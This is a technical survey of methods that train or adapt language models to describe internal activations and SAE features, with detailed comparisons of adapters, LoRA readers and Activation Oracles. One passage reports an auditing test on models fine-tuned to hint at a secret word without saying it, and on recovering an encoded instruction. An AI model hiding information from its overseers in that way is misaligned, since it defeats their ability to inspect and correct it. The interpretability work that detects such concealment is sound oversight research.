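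The adapter also has to be too simple to learn the individual mistakes in the labels. In least-squares regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ measurements, the fitted values keep a fraction $p/n$ of the noise variance on average. A scalar affine adapter for the 8B model has 4,097 parameters and is trained on about 41,000 pairs from Goodfire, so $p/n$ is about one tenth. The comparison is loose, because the labels are text and the frozen model is far from linear, but a full matrix has 16.8 million parameters, far more than the number of training pairs, and so lacks this protection against learning the mistakes.

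The adapter learns errors that many of its training labels share. If a labeller always describes the texts that activate a feature and never the feature's effect on the model's output, the adapter will too. Meng and colleagues warn that their model may inherit such errors and advise against treating its explanations as verified without a separate test.

*SAEExplainer* reports that, for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of rewards for activating the feature raised the generation score by 26 per cent over training on Neuronpedia labels alone. If that means 26 percentage points, the model trained only on labels scored at most 32 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the labels themselves. In that case, imitation without selection did not improve on the labels, much as with the 8B adapter at a single scale.

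The same study measured how often unrelated features get similar descriptions. It took the 10 per cent of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and calculated the share whose descriptions were among the most similar 10 per cent of all pairs. If descriptions had no relation to directions, the share would be 10 per cent. It was 15.9 per cent for the default Neuronpedia labels, so they described very different features in similar terms more often than chance. The share was 6.7 per cent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 per cent for those by the model trained with activation rewards. One default label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it did not activate its feature. The reward-trained model identified the feature as the programming language Dart, and a text based on that description activated the feature more strongly than any example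 stored on Neuronpedia.

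## Training the describing model too, or using a different one

A scalar affine adapter changes a vector so that an unchanged model can describe it. The alternative is to change the describing model, either by adding small trained corrections to its weights or by retraining its later layers. The describing model can also be a different model from the one under study, perhaps a larger one that writes better descriptions or a smaller one that takes less compute to run.

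### Freezing the reader or tuning it

The usual way to tune a large model cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices,

$$W' = W + c\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $c$ is a constant. The product has the same form as the low-rank term $UV^\top$ in an adapter, so at a small rank $r$ it has far fewer trained numbers than $W$. But an adapter applies its term once, to the incoming vector, while LoRA can add one to every weight matrix in the network. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly.

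Pepper and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the describing model's weights unchanged. First, if a model has any special ability to read its own activations, an identical reader keeps all of it, whereas tuning makes the reader less like the subject. Second, a LoRA adds millions of parameters, which leave far more room than a scalar affine map does for learning plausible descriptions with no basis in the vector.

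In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) switch the LoRA off whenever they compute activations, so the vectors come from the original model and tuning changes only the describing model. This weakens another objection, that tuning alters the model under study.

The main argument for tuning the describing model is flexibility. Pepper's adapters are always used to answer one question, "What does the placeholder mean?" An activation from the middle of a conversation may represent the subject, the user's mood and an earlier instruction at once, and a single definition has to leave most of this out. A tuned describing model can learn to answer whichever question the user asks and to take many activations together. Pepper's group suggests that an adapter could also be trained on varied questions, but has not tried it.

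The two approaches perform about equally on the same data and with a single question. Pepper's group trained rank-4 LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with the group's own adapters.

| Test | LoRA | Adapter | Form of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics from contrastive vectors, recall at 1 | 81.6% | 82.9% | full affine |
| Goodfire SAE features, hit rate | 62.3% | 59.2% | scalar affine |

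Each figure has a sampling error of 0.6 points, so the gap on topics could be chance, but LoRA's three-point lead on SAE features is probably real. That lead is small given that a rank-4 LoRA on every linear layer of this model trains about 10 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for the scalar affine adapter. However, the experiment tests only one low rank and no free questions, which are the main reason to tune.

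### Making questions and answers from ordinary text

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, treats reading activations as question answering. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the training data are synthetic conversations in which a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) gives the assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. The model under study processes the conversation, and the researchers save its activations from the system prompt, the user's message, or the user's message together with the reply. The describing model gets these activations, without the text, and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training raises the probability of the known answer, such as "Formal and professional". When the activations come from the user's message, they contain only the information about the instruction that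 attention has carried forward from the system prompt.

Karvonen's group call their readers Activation Oracles. They took 64,000 examples from LatentQA and added two other kinds:

- 336,000 yes-or-no questions, which they made from seven existing classification datasets. A film review, for example, comes with the question "Is this sentiment positive?" Other datasets cover verb tense and whether a statement is true.
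- 600,000 context-prediction examples from web pages and chat logs. The reader gets the activations of one stretch of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after it. These examples need no labels, so any text can supply more of them.

A reader given the activations for a whole sentence could reconstruct the sentence and then classify the reconstructed text. To prevent this shortcut, two-thirds of the yes-or-no examples supply a single activation. The activation's position varies between one and five tokens from the end of the text, because readers trained on a fixed position generalised badly.

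The prompt to the reader names the layer that the activations came from, gives one placeholder per activation, and ends with the question. After the reader's second layer, the program adds each activation $v_i$ to the reader's own activation $h_i$ at the corresponding placeholder:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$. If $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i = (0, 2)$, the result is $(3, 4) + 5 \times (0, 1) = (3, 9)$. The original length of $v_i$ therefore doesn't affect the result, whatever layer or method the vector came from. LatentQA overwrites $h_i$ instead of adding to it. When Karvonen's group tried that, the activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 for injection after the first layer and 100,000 for injection after the second.

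The oracles are rank-64 LoRAs. Training on the million examples took about 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 on H200s for Llama-3.3-70B.

### What more data and more variety add

Karvonen's group tested its oracles on tasks very different from their training data, which included no activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle read activations from a prompt that demanded the word and named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter model followed an instruction it received in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best such method.

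The researchers compared no training, LatentQA's examples alone, those examples plus the yes-or-no questions, and the full mixture. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error in the other two. One test covers facts that exist only in the weights of a fine-tuned model, such as the favourite food of an invented person. The activations come from a prompt that contains only the person's name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full mixture.

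Each stage adds both examples and variety, so this comparison can't show which one helps. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of 400,000 examples each. One set contained only LatentQA's examples and yes-or-no questions, while the other was 60 per cent context prediction. The more varied set gave better results on most measures, even though it had far fewer questions with labelled answers. Training on the full million examples gave even better results, so both amount and variety seem to matter, at least for this model.

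More varied training data also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. A Gemma oracle trained only on LatentQA's examples identified the gender a model had inferred for its user with 91 per cent accuracy at the best learning rate and 65 per cent at the next best. With the full mixture, results were fairly stable at every rate except the highest.

Training on descriptions of SAE features, the main data for small adapters, gave mixed results, and Karvonen's group left them out. The finished oracles often guess wrong. Their training does not teach them to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little basis for it.

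### Retraining the later layers

SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues' method, trains more of the describing model but uses only one question. It injects an SAE feature's decoder direction at the layer the SAE was trained on, and retrains every layer above that point, along with the final normalisation step and the output matrix. The layers below stay frozen. Training them would add little, because they process the same fixed prompt every time and never receive the feature's direction. Freezing them also preserves the activation space in which the direction has its meaning.

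The prompt tells the model to expect an intervention in its hidden states and ends with the words "The target concept is:". At each of the last four tokens of the formatted prompt, the program computes

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v, \qquad \bar n = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\lVert h_s \rVert,$$

where $\hat v$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. The injected vector is then a fifth as long as the activations it joins, on average. An Activation Oracle uses nearly the same formula, but with $\alpha = 1$ and a separate length for each position.

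The method worked best at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B with 48,000 training pairs, where its descriptions agreed with the reference labels for 52.3 to 80.5 per cent of features, depending on the test set. The exact form of the injection, like its strength, mattered little. Agreement stayed between 51 and 54 per cent on the main test set when the researchers reworded the prompt, moved the injection to other tokens, or blended the direction with the activation instead of adding it.

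Model size and layer mattered far more. The table shows agreement on the cleanest labels from the whole SAE, with 12,000 training pairs in every case. The columns show how far through the network the injection happens.

| Model | About 25% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% | 30.4% | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 39.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |

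One likely reason for the decline is that a direction injected near the end of the network has few layers left to turn it into words. Differences between the features may be another, since each layer has its own SAE. Pepper's adapters and the oracles inject at or near the input, which leaves almost the whole network available whichever layer the vector came from.

The trained reader also works with directions from an SAE it was not trained on. When Meng's group gave it directions from a smaller SAE for the same layer, agreement was between 56 and 66 per cent on the three test sets.

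They also tried inputs that no label describes. In one experiment, they injected two directions together, each at half strength. Features for exhaustion and deadlines produced "deadlines and exhaustion", those for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow", and those for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the reader can combine directions it had previously received only separately.

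The effect of reversing a direction's sign is harder to interpret. The reader described the reversed "lessons learned" feature as "lesson plan" and the reversed "recent events" feature as "dates and years". Pairs of features with similar descriptions also had similar descriptions when reversed, even though their directions were almost perpendicular. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the reader has learned how meaning varies with direction. This is difficult to check because an SAE feature never has a negative strength, so no text activates the reversed feature.

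### Reading one model with another

A separate reader needs a way to translate vectors from the model under study into its own coordinates. Meng and colleagues use the affine map described earlier, which they fit on unlabelled educational web pages for a few thousand steps, with 8,192 pairs of activations per step. They can pair activations token by token because the models share a tokenizer. Models that split text differently would first need a way to match their tokens.

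The table compares each small model's own reader, trained on 24,000 labelled pairs, with the 27-billion-parameter reader working through the map.

| Features from | Reader | Training standard | Gold, low-numbered | Gold, whole SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | its own | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B | 18.2% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | its own | 37.6% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B | 32.8% | 49.0% | 32.1% |

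The 27B reader is slightly ahead on the 1B model's features and clearly behind on the 4B model's. None of its three leads is much larger than the sampling error, and the researchers chose which version of the map to keep using the low-numbered set, which biases the result on that set in the map's favour. Still, the 27B reader matches the 1B model's own reader without using any labelled features from the 1B model. This is useful when a model has an SAE but no labelled features.

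*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) handles models from different families, with different tokenizers. Its adapter has about 241 million parameters, many more than Pepper's. The adapter turns one activation into eight vectors, then uses attention with 64 learned queries to collect information from them into 64 soft tokens, which go in front of the question. The researchers chose 64 soft tokens because the longest text in their data is 64 tokens.

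Training has two stages.

1. The reader stays frozen, and the adapter learns to make it reproduce the source text from the activation. This teaches the adapter to write soft tokens that the reader can use.
2. The adapter and a LoRA on the reader train together on about 951,000 questions and answers. Another model wrote these from encyclopedia entries, scientific abstracts, news, tweets and chat requests. A factual question says "this person" or "this place" instead of the name, so that the question does not give away the answer.

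Skipping the first stage consistently worsened the results. The next table gives BERTScores, which measure how closely the answers match the references in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. The researchers adapted LatentQA and Activation Oracles to the same task.

| Method and reader | Qwen3-4B activations | Llama-3.1-8B activations |
|---|---|---|
| UAV, each model reads itself | 0.344 | 0.379 |
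| UAV, Qwen3-4B reads Llama | – | 0.369 |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B reads, LoRA reused from the other model | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA, each model reads itself | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle, each model reads itself | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Untrained method, each model reads itself | −0.199 | −0.136 |

In the third row, the researchers kept a LoRA that had learned to read one model's activations and trained only a new adapter for the other model. This worked as well as full training for Qwen3-4B and somewhat less well for Llama. Much of what the LoRA learns therefore seems to be how to answer questions about soft tokens, rather than how to read one particular model.

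A small reader also saves compute. If the activations are stored in advance, the model under study does not have to stay in memory during training. Reading a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with Qwen3-4B took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data for both stages, compared with 33.6 when Gemma was also the reader. The loss with Qwen3-4B was only slightly higher (1.659 against 1.600). However, every new model under study needs its own adapters.

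Every method scores low in the table, and ratings from two judge models given the source texts help explain why. On factual questions, the judges rated the topic at least partly right in 64 to 70 per cent of a small sample of answers, but the details in only 24 to 30 per cent. For example, a text about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon led to an answer about Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. The 64 soft tokens come from a single activation, which may not hold the details.

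### Whether a model explains itself best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* proposes that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, so a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than another model trained to explain it. The researchers trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's SAE features, then tested them on new features, ordinary activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences.

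The first column below gives a judge's rating of how similar the descriptions are to Neuronpedia's labels. For the other columns, a second model uses the description to predict how strongly each token in a text matches the vector, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. All scores are out of 100.

| Reader | SAE features | Activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
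| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

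The model explains itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B can explain it. But its close relatives do just as well on SAE features, and Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, matches it in every column, so the explaining model evidently doesn't have to be the same as the one it explains. The chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B even explained the base model's features much better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5).

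The researchers' own analysis suggests that similarity between activations is the explanation. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's activations are 97 per cent similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, while Qwen3-8B's are unrelated to them. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 on SAE features when training began with a random map between it and Llama-3.1-8B, and 74.1 when the researchers first fitted the map on ordinary text, as Meng's group did. Most of the apparent advantage of self-explanation on SAE features therefore came from the models using different coordinates for their activations. A larger gap remains on ordinary activations, but the fitted map still left the two models' activations only 21 per cent similar, so poor alignment could account for that too. Qwen3-8B's map started from random values, and the study does not report results with a fitted one.

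The same study has a different kind of evidence, from a task in which the reader predicts what a model will answer after the researchers replace some of its activations. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's answers exactly in 54.1 per cent. But when the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, it still got 59.9 per cent right, so most of its lead over Llama must come from something other than reading that activation.

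The largest gap appeared in a task with no injected activations. The describing model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicts what the target model would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 83.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 58.1 per cent of the time. The advantage is real, but Qwen can get it by working out its own answer to the question, without any insight into its internal states.

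In studies that give the outside reader a well-trained map, the gap between self-reading and outside reading is small. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares self-reading with reading by Qwen3-4B on the same 1,500 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-reading scored 0.010 higher on BERTScore, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 0.020. For Gemma 3 4B, it scored 0.004 lower, with an interval that includes zero. Self-reading had a more consistent lead on factual questions, which depend on finer detail. A larger outside reader can make up the difference. Qwen3-14B scored 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly above Llama's own 0.379. Similarly, a 27B model read Gemma 3 1B's features at least as well as the small model's own reader did.

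Self-reading does make faster progress with few labels. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than one per cent of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score on SAE features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35 per cent. When labels are scarce, the model itself or a close relative is therefore the better starting point. An outside reader makes more sense when there is plenty of unlabelled text for fitting the map, and when the model under study is either too weak to describe its features well or too large to train as a reader.

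## Recovering known topics and unspoken intermediate facts

An adapter's output is easiest to check when researchers already know what the activation represents. Pepper and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, the model reads a request that names an encyclopedia topic, and the adapter must recover the topic from the resulting vector. In the second, the model answers a question that depends on an unstated fact, and the researchers search its activations for that fact.

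### Naming held-out topics

The first test uses Llama-3.1-8B's contrastive vectors for the 4,964 topics held back from training. Recall at 1 is the share of descriptions for which the right topic ranks first among all 49,637 topics, and recall at 100 is the share for which it ranks in the top 100.

| Map and training data | Scales tried | Recall at 1 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full affine, topics | 1 | 82.9% | 98.4% |
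| Untrained | 1 | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Full affine, topics | 6 | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| Scalar affine, topics | 6 | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| Scalar affine, Llama Scope features | 6 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Scalar affine, Goodfire features | 6 | 8.4% | 42.9% |
| Untrained | 6 | 1.3% | 17.2% |

With six scales, the score counts whichever description ranks the right topic highest. Picking that description requires knowing the answer, so 93.7 per cent is the chance that at least one of the six identifies the topic. Someone with a single description of an unknown vector of the same kind should expect it to identify the topic closer to 82.9 per cent of the time.

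The adapter can identify the right topic but get the details wrong. In one example on the group's web page, the untrained method describes a small bay or inlet, while the adapter produces "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". The name is specific enough to retrieve the article, but the lagoon is known for an American air raid in 1944, and historians usually consider Leyte Gulf the largest naval battle.

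The task is also fairly easy for the model, because the request has just named the topic. To check whether the adapter does more than repeat words, Pepper's group asked about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", a request not in the dataset. Four of the five sampled descriptions used the standard term, backpropagation, and the fifth mentioned automatic differentiation, the general technique behind it.

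### The Taboo comparison and model size

A larger model could produce better descriptions simply because it knows more about the topics. To separate this knowledge from the ability to describe activations, Pepper and colleagues trained a full affine adapter for each of four Qwen-2.5 models and compared it with a "Taboo" baseline. In the baseline, the model gets an ordinary prompt, with no injected vector, that asks it to describe a topic specifically enough for someone to guess it without using the topic's name, any part of the name or an obvious synonym.

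Both kinds of description go through the same search. The table gives recall at 100, from the figures Pepper's group published on the web page. The adapter's score is an average over the middle half of each model's layers, with one injection scale.

| Model | Adapter | Taboo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.4% | 93.4% | 19.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.2% | 97.6% | 20.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 81.4% | 97.6% | 16.2 |
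| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.8% | 97.7% | 13.0 |

The untrained method stays below 2 per cent at every size. From 14B to 72B, the adapter's score rises by more than 7 points while the Taboo score barely changes, so greater knowledge of the topics, at least as Taboo measures it, can't explain the gain. The researchers conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general capability, and they see no sign of a plateau at 72B.

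That conclusion depends partly on the measure. The Taboo score was already 97.6 per cent for the 14B model, so it had little room to rise. Counting failures reverses the comparison. Between 7B and 72B, the adapter's failures fall by 41 per cent (from 25.6 to 15.2 per cent of topics), while Taboo failures fall by 66 per cent (from 6.6 to 2.3 per cent). The Taboo score also isn't a strict upper limit, because an adapter is allowed to name the topic.

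The adapters also grow with the models. A full affine map has about 13 million trained parameters for the 7B model and 67 million for the 72B model, because the larger model's activation vectors are longer. Larger models have more layers too, so pooling the middle half of them provides more training vectors.

Comparing the 14B and 32B models partly controls for adapter size, because their activations have the same length and so their adapters are the same size. The 32B model does better on average across layers, but at each model's best layer, recall at 1 is 32.3 per cent for the 32B model and 39.9 per cent for the 14B model. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the equal adapter size may be one reason. Another may be that the 32B model's best layer comes unusually early, 38 per cent of the way through the network, compared with 63 to 73 per cent in the other three models.

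Differences between model families can outweigh size. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reaches 82.9 per cent on the same measure, although its adapter was trained on a single layer rather than many. The Qwen results are good evidence of a trend within one family, but they don't isolate the effect of using a better model to produce the descriptions.

### Searching for an unspoken middle step

The second test uses questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Researchers call Plato the bridge entity because he connects the two facts needed for the answer.

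Pepper's group took the questions from TwoHopFact, a dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). It has 45,595 questions of 52 types, built from the public database Wikidata.

1. Keep a question only if the model can name the bridge entity when asked for it directly, and can also answer the full question immediately. The prompt asks for nothing but a name and includes one example. This left 5,546 questions, or 12 per cent.
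2. Draw 500 of these at random.
3. Take the activations from all 32 layers at 20 token positions.
4. Sample ten descriptions of each activation, using a scalar affine adapter trained on topics.
5. Count the question as a success if any description contains the bridge entity's name or a known alias.

| Method | Questions with at least one hit |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 91.0% |
| Linear probes | 85.6% |
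| Adapter trained on Llama Scope features | 66.4% |
| Untrained | 56.4% |

The untrained method succeeded where the topic-trained adapter failed on only two of the 500 questions.

Pepper and colleagues also publish the full results for one question, about the country where the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born. The model answers "Chile", and the bridge entity is Pablo Neruda. No description names Neruda at any token before "Love". At the last token of "Poems", nine out of ten descriptions name him at layers 6 and 7. At the second token after the question, a marker that introduces the assistant's turn, all ten name him at every layer from 14 to 26. With the untrained method, no more than three out of ten descriptions name him at any layer and token.

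*Hopping Too Late* (2024), an earlier study of two-step questions, focuses on the last token of the bridge entity's description and the last token of the whole prompt. In the Neruda example, the adapter names the poet in all ten descriptions at each position, at layer 22 for the end of the book's title and layer 23 for the last token before the answer. Neruda's name is therefore recoverable at the position where the model produces "Chile".

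### What 91 per cent counts

The Neruda example is unusually clear, as about 12 per cent of its descriptions name the poet. On the 280 questions where both the trained and untrained methods succeeded, an average of 4.26 per cent of the adapter's descriptions named the entity, compared with 0.38 per cent for the untrained method. Pepper's group give no average for all 500 questions, but it is probably lower, because the 280 exclude questions on which the untrained method failed. Some misses are inevitable, since many activations come from tokens before the model has read enough to identify the entity.

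A search this large can also succeed by accident. It covers 32 layers, 20 positions and ten samples, which makes 6,400 descriptions per question, and one hit is enough. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of naming the entity by accident, the chance of at least one accidental hit is

$$1 - (1-p)^{6400}.$$

| Accidental hits per description | Chance of at least one in 6,400 |
|---|---|
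| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% |

Keeping the false-positive rate below 5 per cent would require fewer than about one accidental hit in 125,000 descriptions. Accidental hits would probably cluster on a few famous names, so the average false-positive rate across questions would be lower than the formula gives.

Pepper and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate. Training on encyclopedia topics makes an adapter more likely to name famous people and works, even when its input is a vector of zeros, so it would name more bridge entities by accident than the untrained method. This could explain some of the gap between 91 and 56 per cent.

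A control would take very little work, because the descriptions already exist. For each question, one could search the descriptions for a wrong entity, such as "Pablo Neruda" for the question about *The Republic*. The wrong entity should be of the same kind as the right one, since the words "the author of" may be enough to produce authors' names.

The published results contain some indirect evidence against a high false-positive rate. To line up different questions, the researchers mark the first token at which either method names the entity in more than 0.1 per cent of descriptions. Each token has only 320 descriptions per method, so a single hit is enough to meet this threshold. They observe that this token typically makes the entity identifiable, as "Republic" does. If accidental hits were common, the first hit would often come earlier. In the Neruda example, the adapter produced 1,920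 descriptions for the six tokens before "Love" without a hit.

An average hit rate of 4.26 per cent is about 270 hits per question, far too many to attribute to chance. Chance is mainly a concern for questions with only a few hits, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 455 successes had so few. Even repeated hits don't establish that the activation represents Plato. It may represent only the book, and the describing model may add the author from its own knowledge.

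### Linear probes on the same questions

The probes are a useful comparison because they generate no text. Pepper's group trained one linear probe per layer to convert an activation into the vector that GTE-large, the text-embedding model from the topic search, assigns to the matching text. The probe's predicted vector is then matched to the closest entries in a fixed set of entities.

At the best single layer, the adapter found the bridge entity for 73.0 per cent of questions and the probe for 67.0 per cent. With all layers and positions pooled, the adapter found it for 91.0 per cent and the probe for 85.6 per cent. The adapter's leads are modest but probably real, since they are roughly two to three times the sampling error.

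The probes' high score suggests that most of the entities can be found without a language model to elaborate on the activation. But the pooled probes get many chances per question, and texts about *The Republic* and Plato probably have similar embeddings, so a probe could find Plato from an activation that represents only the book. The adapter's clearer advantages are practical, since one adapter replaces 32 probes and needs no list of possible answers.

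### From single concepts to mixed activations

The adapter's success is unexpected because these activations differ greatly from its training data. The researchers trained it on vectors from one layer and one token position, after subtracting everything the topics had in common. In the two-step test, it receives ordinary activations from every layer and many positions. Besides the bridge entity, these may represent the current word, the grammar of the sentence and the kind of answer the question requires.

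Scaling a mixed activation to length one weakens each part. Suppose an activation is an equal sum of $k$ perpendicular directions $\phi_i$, each of length one. With injection scale $s$, the soft token is

$$z = \frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i + b.$$

With 25 directions, Plato's direction contributes a fifth of what it would alone. Multiplying $s$ by five restores its contribution but strengthens the other 24 directions by the same factor. The prompt is worded for a single meaning, so the describing model has to pick one part or blend several. This may be one reason so few descriptions name the entity.

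Pepper and colleagues call the transfer "somewhat surprising". The form of the adapter may help, since a scalar affine map multiplies every direction by the same factor and so preserves the proportions of the mixture. It may also help that the model's own layers routinely process mixed activations. The researchers suggest that training on topics may have worked better than training on SAE features because bridge entities resemble encyclopedia topics. The result therefore shows that an adapter can pick a familiar kind of concept out of a mixture, but it is weaker evidence about moods, intentions or other content that an encyclopedia list hardly covers.

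### A benchmark with stronger controls

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) address the missing controls with a different method, Concept Lens. It searches for concepts of two to four tokens, such as "black hole". A lens that ranks single tokens can show only part of such a concept.

1. A lens ranks the vocabulary for the activation. The researchers use J-lens, which estimates how a change in the activation affects the model's final layer on average, or R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers.
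2. The model completes promising first tokens into whole concepts, with the original question in view. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. Each candidate goes into a fixed text that continues with a sentence about the capital of France. The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, provide a vector for the candidate.
4. The program ranks the candidates together with all single tokens by how well they match the original activation.

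Each of the benchmark's 2,400 fill-in questions describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. A question counts as a success if the concept ranks in the top ten at any layer in a band fixed beforehand. On average over five models, R-lens succeeded on 54.5 per cent of questions and J-lens on 36.6 per cent. Template Lens, which relies on a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, reached 21.7 per cent.

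For Llama-3.1-8B, the R-lens figure was 61.9 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the adapter's 91 per cent, because Gong and colleagues kept questions even when the model could not answer them. They also searched much less widely, checking ten places at each of 26 layers, which gave 260 chances per question instead of 6,400. Shuffling the rankings gave a success rate below 0.1 per cent for every model.

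A stricter control pairs questions that ask for the same property of different concepts, then replaces one question's activation with its partner's while keeping the list of candidates fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, this swap reduced the share of questions with the right concept in the top ten from 71.1 to 0.7 per cent, so the ranking depends on the activation. The same swap would be a good test for an adapter.

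Concept Lens has an advantage over the adapter because it is given the question when it proposes candidates. Without any clue from the lens, the Llama model still proposed the right concept often enough to reach a final success rate of 41.3 per cent. On Qwen3.6-27B, leaving out the clue raised the rate from 40.3 to 52.8 per cent.

Success rates can also depend heavily on searching many layers. At one fixed layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found only 2.8 per cent of the concepts with R-lens and 1.1 per cent with J-lens. Oracle Lens, a trained reader that is closer to an adapter because it writes free phrases, mentioned 2.2 per cent. These figures understate what the methods can do, because the layer lies just before the region where first tokens become easy to read.

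### Whether the model uses the middle step

Finding Plato in an activation does not establish that the model used Plato to reach "Athens". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes how a model can answer correctly without recalling and combining the two facts, for example because it learned a direct association between *The Republic* and Athens. The filter in the adapter experiment doesn't exclude questions that the model can answer this way.

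The order in which entities become readable is not a reliable guide either. In a model trained on two-step facts, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an orderly progression, with strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, where the second step begins. In general-purpose models, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that the final answer often becomes readable as early as the bridge entity, or earlier. The second result doesn't fit a simple account in which the model first retrieves Plato and then his birthplace.

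Changing the activation is a more direct test. Gong and colleagues removed the direction for one question's concept and added the direction for a paired question's concept. On Llama-3.1-8B with R-lens, the paired question's answer then appeared among the ten most likely answers in 50.0 per cent of trials, compared with 3.6 per cent when they added a random direction of the same strength. So in many cases the model's answer depends on directions of this kind.

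They also point out that nothing guarantees that a model represents the intermediate concept at all. This makes the adapter's failures, as well as its successes, harder to interpret. In some of the 45 questions where the adapter never named the bridge entity, the model may have taken a shortcut without representing that entity.

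## Testing whether a description comes from the activation

An adapter can produce a correct description that depends little on the activation. The describing model may recover the source text and answer from general knowledge, or it may guess from the wording of the question. The first thing to test is therefore whether it could have written the description without the activation. The second is whether the details are true, since a description that does depend on the activation can still contain false ones. The third is whether the model under study uses the information described, since even a true description can concern information that the model never uses.

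### Answering from the source text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define privileged information as what a researcher can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They started with six question sets that earlier papers had used to evaluate describing models. In each set, the model under study processes a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the describing model has to name a related object, such as the dollar.

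They then added a baseline that earlier evaluations had lacked, giving the same describing model the source text and the question in an ordinary prompt, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

| Method | Input besides the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | one layer's activations at every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, untrained | the activation at one token | 38% | 27% |
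| Ordinary prompt | the source text | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beats the ordinary prompt on average. The describing models still needed the activations, since without the text they had no other way to find out which country the question was about. But the questions can't show whether a model read the fact from the activation, or read only "United States" there and recalled the dollar from its own knowledge.

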